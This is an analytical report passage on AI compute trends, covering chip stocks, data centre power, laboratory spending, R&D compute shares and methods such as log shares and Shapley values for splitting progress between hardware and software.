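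According to Epoch AI's figures from October 2026, the capacity that chip makers added each quarter grew fastest in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, at roughly sixfold a year. Since 2024 it has grown at about 2.5-fold a year. These additions can grow at a different rate from the total stock for several years. If the stock tripled to 20 million in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, chip makers added about 13 million that year. Additions 2.5 times as large in 2026 would bring the stock to about 53 million, a 2.7-fold rise. If additions kept growing at that pace, growth in the stock would settle at 2.5-fold too. Over five years, 3.3-fold annual growth gives a factor of about 390, and 2.5-fold growth a factor of about 98.

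Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. The signs may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since NVIDIA had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

### Clusters, sites and electricity

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers the largest individual machines, using a dataset that includes an estimated 10 to 20 percent of existing AI supercomputer capacity. In this dataset, the performance of the leading systems grew about 2.5-fold a year because the number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and by 2024 xAI's Colossus had 200,000. Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year and power needs 2.0-fold. Dividing performance growth by these figures gives annual improvements of about 1.3-fold per dollar and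 1.25-fold per watt.

Researchers can track the construction of newer sites. Epoch AI examines satellite images, building permits and company statements, and sometimes takes drone or thermal images. When it knows which chips a site has, it estimates the site's power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip. Otherwise it infers the power from the visible cooling equipment, which is less reliable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes an early version of its database, which covered 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 2026, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

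Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the New Carlisle site, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Colossus 2 follows with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene with 824 MW. These figures cover only the computing equipment. Unless it has better evidence for a particular site, Epoch AI assumes that cooling and other overheads add about a fifth at the sites of companies such as Amazon and Google, and about two fifths elsewhere. About 80 percent of the estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the ten percent gap between the top two sites is too small to show which is larger. The figures measure the power a site can draw, which may be more than it uses.

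Since mid-2024, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months (about 2.3-fold a year), and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months (about 3.3-fold a year). Capacity has grown faster than power because chips now do more work per watt. Epoch AI's list of record holders starts in August 2024 with a Google site that had 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 the next month and 200,000 in February 2025, and New Carlisle reached 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts (GW) of power, comparable to New York State.

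None of these series measures the size of a training run, because one site can host many jobs for different users and one run can use several sites. Between 2019 and 2025, the leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. The periods and samples differ somewhat, but a twofold gap each year is large enough that runs must also have grown because they lasted longer, used a larger share of the available machines, kept the chips busier or used arithmetic that a chip can do faster.

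### Price-performance and spending

To separate these causes, one can write the compute of a training run as a product of five terms:

C = M × P × s × u × T

M is the value of the chips that a laboratory owns or rents, and P is price-performance, the FLOP/s that each dollar of hardware buys. Their product is the rated speed of the laboratory's fleet. The share of the fleet assigned to the training run is s, the utilisation is u, and the running time is T.

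Suppose price-performance doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the other four terms together must grow about 3.5-fold a year (5 / 1.41). On a logarithmic scale, price-performance accounts for 0.15 of the 0.70 orders of magnitude of annual growth, or a little over a fifth.

Recent estimates of price-performance growth are slightly lower than this. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI chips had historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site that reports Epoch AI's findings, gave 37 percent in the same month. The supercomputer data above imply about 32 percent. At these rates, price-performance doubles every 26 to 32 months, and the other terms must account for 3.6- to 3.8-fold growth a year.

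Chip purchase prices also don't reliably show what a laboratory pays to rent chips. According to Epoch AI, strong demand raised the hourly rental price of AI chips by about 30 percent in 2026. A laboratory renting the same chip after that increase gets about 23 percent less computing per dollar.

Spending has grown much faster than price-performance. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts growth in compute spending at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. With OpenAI's rate and a 37 percent improvement in price-performance, a rough division of fivefold growth looks like this:

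| Term | Growth per year | OOM per year | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.37× | 0.14 | 20% |
| Spending | 3× | 0.48 | 68% |
| Share of fleet, utilisation and run length | 1.2× | 0.09 | 12% |

The last row is an uncertain residual. Anthropic's fourfold growth in spending would already give more than fivefold growth in compute, leaving nothing for the other terms. Both companies' spending also includes the cost of serving customers, which may not grow at the same rate as training costs. With either company's spending figure, though, most of the growth in physical compute came from bigger budgets, and much less came from better value from each chip.

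OpenAI's disclosed datacentre capacity provides a check on the first two rows of the table. It was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) uses the power needs of successive NVIDIA chips to convert these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year, which is close to the product of the two rows. Power grew about 9.5-fold over the same period, so more efficient chips contributed a factor of about 1.8.

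Other laboratories disclose less, so estimates for them are less certain. The 90 percent interval for OpenAI at the end of 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. For Google DeepMind it runs from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. The medians for the five largest developers add up to about 6.1 million, under half of the 16 million thought to be running worldwide at the time. A leading laboratory's computing capacity can therefore grow faster than the world's for some years if the laboratory takes a larger share of the total.

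### How much of a laboratory's computing goes to the final run

Before training a model for release, a laboratory runs experiments, generates synthetic data and trains other models that it does not release. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that, or 10 percent, on the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5.

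One company in one year might be unusual. In January 2026, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents gave their R&D compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those totals with the estimated cost of each company's released models. They converted training compute into money with the formula

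cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For example, a training run of 10^25 FLOP on H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, needs about 11 million chip-hours at 25 percent utilisation and costs $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Utilisation of 15 percent would raise the cost to $37 million, and 35 percent would lower it to $16 million. Denain and Wu did not know the true utilisation or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges.

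| Company | R&D compute spending | Part spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Followers might spend a larger share of their R&D budgets on final training runs, since they can copy what has worked elsewhere and skip some experiments. MiniMax's spending is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one product, the Hailuo 02 video model, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2 percent, but this is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes the work on them.

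These percentages are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug. If experiments ran at 20 percent utilisation and final runs at 35 percent, final runs that took 10 percent of the spending would account for about 16 percent of the FLOP.

Anthropic's IPO filing gives a newer but coarser split, since it does not separate final training runs from other compute use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, at least 66 percent of it on training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the total was $2.33 billion and the minimum share was about 52 percent. Total compute spending rose 3.8-fold and the R&D part about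 4.9-fold, so R&D compute grew partly because Anthropic gave it a larger share of spending. OpenAI's R&D share fell between 2024 and 2025, when its compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and serving users.

These shares leave room for a training run to grow without new hardware. If a laboratory with 100,000 H100s gives 30 percent of them to a run for 60 days at 30 percent utilisation, the run performs about 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If the next run uses 60 percent of the same chips for 120 days at 40 percent utilisation, it performs 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. This 5.3-fold increase is slightly more than a year of growth at the historical trend.

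Developers can gain only so much by giving final training runs a larger share of their compute, using chips more fully or training for longer, because neither share nor utilisation can pass 100 percent and a very long run delays the product. These one-off gains can still cover a large part of a hundredfold threshold. A laboratory that puts 10 percent of its R&D compute into final runs could in principle make them ten times larger by cancelling all its other research, but this would also stop the experiments that improve its software.

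### A rule for borderline gains

Some improvements are hard to classify as hardware or software. This decomposition counts a gain as physical compute if it raises the number of operations the chips perform in the training run, and as software efficiency otherwise. Some gains counted as physical compute therefore need no new equipment, and these should also be listed separately.

| Item | Where the gain counts | New equipment? |
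|---|---|---|
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Extra operations in C; any loss of quality lowers A | Partly: the chip needs suitable circuits |
| Faster kernels, the small programs that run on the chip | C, through utilisation | No |
| Better networking | C, through utilisation and larger clusters | Mostly |
| More memory bandwidth | C, through utilisation | Yes |
| Specialised chips | C, for operations performed on the actual model | Yes |

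Lower precision makes the largest single difference to FLOP counts. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a laboratory that switches to 8-bit can about double its FLOP count on the same chips. If the coarser rounding harms training, each operation contributes a little less. For capacity figures, analysts should compare all years at one precision, or a change of number format will look like a larger stock of chips. Makers of specialised chips may also advertise speeds that include multiplications by zero, which analysts should exclude because the chip skips them.

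The rule for classifying gains as hardware or software can noticeably shift the hardware share. Suppose that over five years physical compute grows fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold. Physical compute then contributes 3.49 orders of magnitude and software 2.39, so the hardware share is 59 percent. Suppose also that the physical growth includes a doubling from 8-bit arithmetic and a 1.5-fold gain in utilisation from better kernels. Counting both as software would transfer 0.48 orders of magnitude and cut the hardware share to 51 percent. If software progress were slightly faster, the same reclassification would cut the share to below half.

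Memory and networking change the totals most when chips are used to run models. To generate text, a chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory, so its arithmetic circuits are idle much of the time. By Epoch AI's index of inference performance, which accounts for memory and communication between chips, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of rated computing capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents. Under the rule, this extra factor enters C only when it lets the chips perform more operations, and it does not change their rated speed.

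The effect also applies to training, because reinforcement learning involves generating many answers and scoring them. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent for reinforcement learning in their main account and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, much lower than for pre-training. If better memory raised utilisation from 5 to 10 percent, the run would perform twice as many operations in the same time, but rated chip speed would not reflect the gain.

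### Training compute of closed models in 2026

Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. Outsiders know more about the datacentres of 2026 than about the models trained in them. They can see a site's cooling equipment from above, but not how many of its chips were used to train a particular model, for how long or at what numerical precision.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, informally estimates that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP. The calculation starts from 300 MW of capacity, enough for about 200,000 H100s with a combined 8-bit speed of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Three months at 40 percent utilisation then gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. This describes a run that Anthropic could have carried out, and none of the figures come from a record of the actual training.

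The estimate is 2.6 times the figure for Grok 4. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic, the same chips would have performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 4's total. A 16-bit run half as long would fall below that total. The guess fits both training compute still growing several-fold a year and hardly any growth since mid-2025.

Even published FLOP totals would not show how much computing went into experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, one of the biggest unknowns is how laboratories divide their R&D spending between staff, data, experiments and inference. They ask AI companies to publish this breakdown.

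## Rules for dividing the credit between software and hardware

Even with exact figures for physical compute and software efficiency, analysts need a rule for dividing the credit, because training a model requires both and some gains appear only when the two improve together. They divide it by shares of logarithmic growth, by the Shapley value, or by asking what would have happened if one factor had not changed. In each case, "hardware" means everything that raises physical compute, including bigger budgets.

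### Log shares

The hardware share in the earlier examples is a log share:

hardware share = ln(growth in C) / ln(growth in E)

Suppose physical compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency grows 6.3-fold. Effective compute then grows about 28-fold, and the hardware share is ln 4.5 / ln 28.35 = 1.50 / 3.34, or 45 percent. Software accounts for the other 55 percent.

The base of the logarithm does not affect the shares. If both growth rates are steady, the shares are the same over one year as over five. The two shares always add up to 100 percent, but one of them can be negative. For example, if a laboratory halves its physical compute while its software becomes four times as efficient, effective compute doubles, so the hardware share is −100 percent and the software share is 200 percent.

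According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency twofold to sixfold. These rates put the hardware share between 47 and 70 percent. Faster software estimates lower it further:

| Software gain per year | Hardware share if compute grows 5× a year |
|---|---|
| 2× | 70% |
| 3× | 59% |
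| 6× | 47% |
| 10× | 41% |
| 20× | 35% |
| 60× | 28% |

The last row combines the 60-fold rate, which is the top of MIRI's range for catch-up progress, with compute growth at the frontier. These figures describe different groups of developers, so the row is a poor estimate for either group.

Because A is a residual, the log share gives software any gain that needed both factors.

### The Shapley value

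Suppose that new software on the old hardware doubles effective compute, new hardware running the old software raises it tenfold, and the two together raise it 100-fold. Multiplying the separate effects would give a 20-fold gain. The combined gain is five times as large because, in this example, the new software works better in larger runs.

Adding the software first gives it credit for a doubling and leaves a 50-fold gain for the hardware. Adding the hardware first gives each factor a tenfold gain. Since the data do not favour either order, the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory, takes the average:

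| Order | Software adds | Hardware adds |
|---|---|---|
| Software first | 0.30 OOM | 1.70 OOM |
| Hardware first | 1.00 OOM | 1.00 OOM |
| Average | 0.65 OOM | 1.35 OOM |
| Share of the total | 33% | 67% |

The extra factor of five is the interaction, and each side gets half of it on the logarithmic scale. With three factors there are six possible orders, and the calculation averages over all of them. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, chose this method partly because it is the only one with a certain set of desirable properties, including that the parts add up to the whole and that interchangeable factors receive equal credit. These are reasonable requirements for dividing a total, but they do not show that each side caused half of the interaction.

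Software's share also depends on the scale. On the ordinary scale, effective compute rises from 1 to 100, a gain of 99 units. Software adds 1 unit if it comes first and 90 if it comes second, for an average of 45.5, so its share is 46 percent instead of the 33 percent on the logarithmic scale. If the two factors multiply without interacting, Shapley shares on the logarithmic scale equal log shares.

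### Holding one factor still

A counterfactual comparison removes one change and keeps the other. In the same example, effective compute grew 100-fold, or 2.00 orders of magnitude. Without the new hardware, it would have grown only twofold, a loss of 1.70 orders of magnitude. Without the new software, it would have grown tenfold, a loss of 1.00.

| Rule | Software | Hardware | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
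| Log share | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Shapley value, logarithmic scale | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Loss if the factor stands still | 50% | 85% | 135% |

The counterfactual losses add up to more than 100 percent because removing either factor also removes all of the gain that depends on both. Each factor's log share is 50 percent because physical compute grew tenfold and the remaining gain, which is credited to software, was also tenfold.

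In some fields of computing, researchers can test old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes one such test by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who worked with SAT solvers, programs that search for values that make a logical formula true. They ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so software and hardware had contributed about equally. Koch and colleagues made a similar comparison for optimisation problems between about 2001 and 2020. Hardware became 20 times faster, while algorithms gave a 9-fold gain on linear programs and a 50-fold gain on mixed-integer programs, which also require some answers to be whole numbers. On a log scale, hardware therefore contributed 58 percent of the total gain on linear programs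 and 43 percent on mixed-integer ones.

In AI, the software half of this test is easier to run than the hardware half. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy took a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and added modern training techniques without using more data or compute. Its error rate fell by about 60 percent. The opposite experiment, training a network designed in 2012 with the compute of a current frontier model, would cost about as much as training the frontier model did. Researchers therefore fit an equation to existing models and use it to predict how untested combinations of software and hardware would perform.

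### Shapley results for image recognition and text

Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such an equation to a dataset of about a hundred networks tested on ImageNet. They predicted how often a network's first guess is correct from its release year, its training compute and the number of images in its training set:

accuracy ≈ σ(a + b × years since 2012 + c × log compute) × σ(d + e × years since 2012 + f × log images)

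Here σ is the S-shaped curve introduced earlier for benchmark scores, and a to f are fitted parameters. Because the two parts multiply, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. The year stands in for better algorithms. Erdil and Besiroglu then took pairs of well-known networks, replaced the older network's year, compute and data with the newer one's, one at a time in every possible order, and averaged the predicted gains.

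| From and to | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no change |
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 65% | 35% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Epoch AI summarises the results as roughly 45 percent from compute, 45 percent from algorithms and 10 percent from data. The scale hardly mattered here. When Erdil and Besiroglu measured the gains in log-odds, which stretch out differences near 0 and 100 percent accuracy, the algorithms' share changed by less than two percentage points for every pair. The predictions for combinations nobody built are a larger concern, and the paper warns that the equation may not hold far outside the observed range.

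*Algorithmic progress in language models* applied the same method to text, using the scaling law with growing parameter and data efficiency. It divided the credit for the fall in perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In the table below, "scaling" combines the contributions of more parameters and training tokens.

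| From and to | Scaling | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to Gopher (2021) | 78% | 22% |
| LSTM (2016) to GPT-3 (2021) | 89% | 11% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |
| Transformer (2018) to Gopher (2021) | 87% | 13% |

The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which was common before the transformer, is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads text one token at a time. Gopher is a large language model from DeepMind. Across all the pairs, scaling accounts for about 60 to 95 percent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 percent. The scaling share includes the contribution of larger datasets, so the comparable figure for image recognition is the combined share of compute and data, about 55 percent.

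Software's share appears to shrink after the transformer, but Ho has since cautioned that the decline is not robust. The equation also assumes that software efficiency grows at the same rate every year. GPT-2 came out a year after the 2018 transformer and was a large step up in scale, so the calculation was bound to credit most of that step to scaling. Software's share can fall even when software progress doesn't slow. If software efficiency grows threefold a year while growth in physical compute speeds up from twofold to fivefold a year, software's log share falls from 61 to 41 percent. The paper similarly explains the decline by a rise in the growth of spending on compute around 2018, while the estimated rate of algorithmic progress did not clearly fall.

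Both sets of results predate the first reasoning models, and the text study leaves out post-training, so its range of 60 to 95 percent is not an estimate for 2026 models.

### Shares of effective compute and shares of improvement

*Algorithmic progress in language models* also estimates that physical compute grew about a million-fold and software efficiency 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, which gives hardware a log share of 58 percent. The million-fold figure is rounded up, since doubling every six months for nine years gives only about 260,000-fold growth, but using the smaller number lowers the share only to 56 percent. The Shapley table attributes 78 percent of the improvement from the 2012 recurrent network to Gopher to scaling. The two shares cover different dates and also divide different quantities, since the log share divides growth in effective compute and the Shapley calculation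 divides a fall in perplexity.

The log share and the Shapley value can differ substantially, as an artificial case shows. Suppose software efficiency rises tenfold and physical compute 1,000-fold, so effective compute rises from 1 to 10,000 and hardware's log share is 75 percent. Now take a test that a model passes only when its effective compute reaches 500. Better hardware alone is enough to pass, and better software alone is not, so the Shapley value gives hardware all the credit. If the pass mark is 5,000, a model needs both improvements, and each receives 50 percent. Changing the difficulty of the test therefore changes the Shapley shares even though the systems and their log share stay the same.

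Productivity is even further removed from effective compute. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers work tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. He assigned each person at random to one of 13 language models or to a control group without AI. Each later year of model release reduced the logarithm of task time by about 0.083, or roughly 8 percent. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced it by 0.061. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year in the sample, so it accounts for

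0.061 × log₁₀ 6.1 ≈ 0.048

of the annual 0.083. The remaining 0.035 is a residual that Merali calls algorithmic progress, though it also includes people getting better at using the models. His abstract puts the split at 56 percent compute and 44 percent algorithms, while these figures, like his closing discussion, give 58 and 42.

The estimate of the compute effect is too imprecise to make either version very reliable. If compute had no effect on task time, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about 31 percent of the time. The division also depends on which outcome is measured. On the analytical tasks, grades for work the models did alone rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for each tenfold increase in compute, but grades for work people did with the models did not rise. An analyst who measured the quality of assisted work would therefore have found no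 gain to credit to compute.

### The start, the end and the reference model

The choice of dates can change whether hardware or software gets most of the credit, so an analyst could favour either one by ending or starting the series in early 2024. Earlier arithmetic from the capability trend implied that software grew about 2-fold a year before April 2024 and 15-fold a year after it, with physical compute growing fourfold a year throughout. Taken at face value, those rates give hardware a 67 percent share before April 2024 and a 34 percent share after it. A four-year window centred on that date gives 45 percent.

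Even when the dates are fixed, software efficiency still depends on which older method serves as the reference. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. They use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Their software advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year, because the gap between the two designs widens as training runs get larger, but their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at about twofold.

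Suppose physical compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate the paper uses for notable models. The hardware share is then 74 percent with the LSTM as the reference and 100 percent with the ordinary transformer, even though the new models are the same in both calculations. A hardware share therefore needs a stated reference method, as well as a start date, an end date and a measure of capability.

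### Description and cause

The log share works well for describing how effective compute grew. It uses the two quantities in the identity, and anyone can recalculate it when an estimate changes. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing an improvement in a score, where the factors interact and the shares must add up to 100 percent. Neither supports a counterfactual claim such as "without the growth in hardware, AI would have made only half as much progress", which depends on what would have happened to software in the meantime.

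If physical compute had stayed at its 2012 level, software might also have improved more slowly, because experiments need compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that growing compute, rather than the passage of time, produced much of the measured software progress. Hardware's causal contribution would then be larger than its log share. But developers may also have favoured methods that work best in large runs because they expected to have more compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a long-term limit on compute, developers might instead have become better at using small runs, as some academic laboratories already have. The loss from frozen hardware would then be smaller than the loss calculated by keeping the recorded software unchanged.

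Software work can also be necessary for growth that the accounts record as hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard to keep utilisation steady as chips get faster and training runs spread across more of them. If utilisation starts and ends at 40 percent, the log share records no contribution from that work. But if utilisation would have dropped to 20 percent without it, physical compute would have been half as large.

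## Software gains that appear only with more compute

The identity E = A × C assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Some methods do, but others save little in small runs and a lot in large ones, so a laboratory gets most of the benefit only after it has bought more chips. Standard accounting still credits that benefit to software.

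### Lower curves and steeper curves

For a single training method, loss often falls with compute as a power law:

L − L₀ = k × C^(−a)

L − L₀ is the part of the loss that training can remove, and k and a are constants that depend on the method. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, L − L₀ is a straight line whose slope depends on a. A method with a smaller k and the same a has a lower line, so it reduces the compute needed by the same factor for runs of every size. A method with a larger a has a steeper line, so its advantage grows as runs get bigger.

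Suppose the old method has a = 0.06, the new one has a = 0.09, and both perform equally well at 10^16 FLOP.

| Compute used with the new method | Compute the old method would need | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 10^16 FLOP | 1× |
| 10^18 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP | 10× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 100× |

A laboratory that adopts the new method at 10^16 FLOP gains nothing at first. If it then scales up to 10^20 FLOP only by buying chips, its physical compute grows by four orders of magnitude, while its effective compute, measured in units of the old method, grows by six. Log accounting attributes the extra two orders of magnitude, a third of the total, to software, even though the laboratory didn't change its software while scaling up.

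### Looking for a 22,000-fold gain

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether real improvements behave this way. They wanted to know which inventions made up the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for the decade to 2023.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a system to see how much it contributes. They varied a small transformer's activation functions, word-order encoding, normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range), learning-rate schedule and optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters). For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

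The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for all the changes, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but together the changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. Estimates that multiply results from separate papers can therefore be much too high.

For components that were hard to test, the team used published estimates of twofold for mixture-of-experts designs, 1.68-fold for better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) and at most threefold for better data. The product of these estimates and 7.9 is about 80, which leaves a factor of about 275 unexplained.

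### Training the same designs at several sizes

The team then trained three designs at a range of sizes: a modern transformer, a "retro" transformer with four components changed back to older versions, and an LSTM of the kind researchers used before 2017. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team tuned the learning rate for each design, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute.

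The modern and retro transformers had almost the same slope, so the four later components lower the curve without making it steeper. Choosing Adam or SGD as the optimiser also made little difference to the slope. The LSTM's slope was clearly shallower. At a loss of 5.3, which a transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. At a loss of 4.4, which takes a transformer roughly 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. These figures come from a revised version of the paper, which tested larger LSTMs than the first version, where the figures were 6.3 and 26.

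Another scale-dependent gain came from a rule for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 putting most extra compute into model size, so that tenfold more compute meant about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow about equally. Their rule became known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

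Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to the newer one, assuming the newer one is correct. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.1-fold for a run of 10^18 FLOP, 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18-fold at 10^24. Kaplan's rule did little harm at the sizes he had tested, and the harm appeared only when developers applied it to much larger runs. However, it is unclear how many developers followed either rule.

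Extending the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's trend value for notable models in 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Part of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| All scale-independent changes | 2.6× | 12% |

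The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the logarithmic gain. The first version of the paper estimated larger total gains, 6,930-fold at 2023 compute and 21,400-fold at 2025 compute (about 10^23 FLOP). It also estimated that a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give in the same time. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the difference as software progress of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale.

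### How far the extrapolation holds

The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the 3,360-fold figure is an extrapolation across more than four orders of magnitude of compute. Over that range, an error of 0.1 in the exponent relating the gain to compute would change the result 2.5-fold. The paper's sensitivity test, which varies the fitted exponents, gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Even the lowest total is far above the gain at small scale, so the test supports the claim that the gain grows with compute much more strongly than it supports the 3,360-fold estimate.

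The LSTM is also a difficult baseline because engineers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and far less time on LSTMs. A better training recipe might make the LSTM's curve steeper. In the team's tests, turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team turned dropout off for the main experiments but could not search every setting at every size.

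Other work offers some support. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers scale better than LSTMs at modelling speech. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), by Sanderson and colleagues, reports experiments with nanoGPT, a compact program for training small GPT-style models. Components such as newer position encodings and layer normalisation gave gains of around 1.7-fold, which fits the small gains in the MIT ablations. Sanderson and colleagues also proposed that the gains from major transitions, such as the one from LSTMs to transformers, depend on scale, and estimated the transformer's gain at 20- to 50-fold around 10^19 FLOP. The nanoGPT runs can't establish that dependence by themselves, because it would appear mostly in much larger runs.

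The MIT curves imply a transformer gain of about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels, while *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 60-fold. The estimates are close enough to make a steeper transformer curve plausible up to about 10^19 FLOP. Beyond that, the curve remains unchecked up to 10^22 FLOP, because nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute.

Data is the largest gap in the pre-training account. The team did not compare datasets, and it left its threefold estimate for data out of the 3,360-fold total because the estimate was so uncertain. In a large 2024 comparison, Li and colleagues found that most web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, but they claimed a tenfold gain for the best one. Better data may also make scaling curves steeper, in which case some of its benefit also depends on scale. The team's study leaves out post-training, including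 the reasoning methods that became important after the period it covers.

The 3,360-fold total is about a seventh of the 22,000-fold gain the team set out to explain. Data and the many small changes the team did not test could account for the rest, but Whitfill's selection-bias objection could also lower the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, leaving less to explain. The two big transitions are in the past, and the experiments provide little evidence on whether the faster software progress estimated since 2023 depends on scale, because much of that progress comes from data and post-training.

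### A model in which algorithms wait for compute

Cunningham and colleagues consider the MIT results conclusive evidence that the simple product of software efficiency and compute is the wrong model. That seems too strong for current frontier systems, given the length of the extrapolation. But they also give an extreme alternative that shows clearly how the accounting can fail. Let Q be capability, Z the quality of the best known algorithms and C physical training compute, all in arbitrary units. Then

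Q = min(Z, C) × C

The term min(Z, C) is whichever of Z and C is smaller. Algorithms better than the available compute can support add nothing until compute catches up. If Z stays at 1,000 while a laboratory buys more chips, the results are:

| Physical compute C | Capability Q | Measured software efficiency Q / C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
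| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

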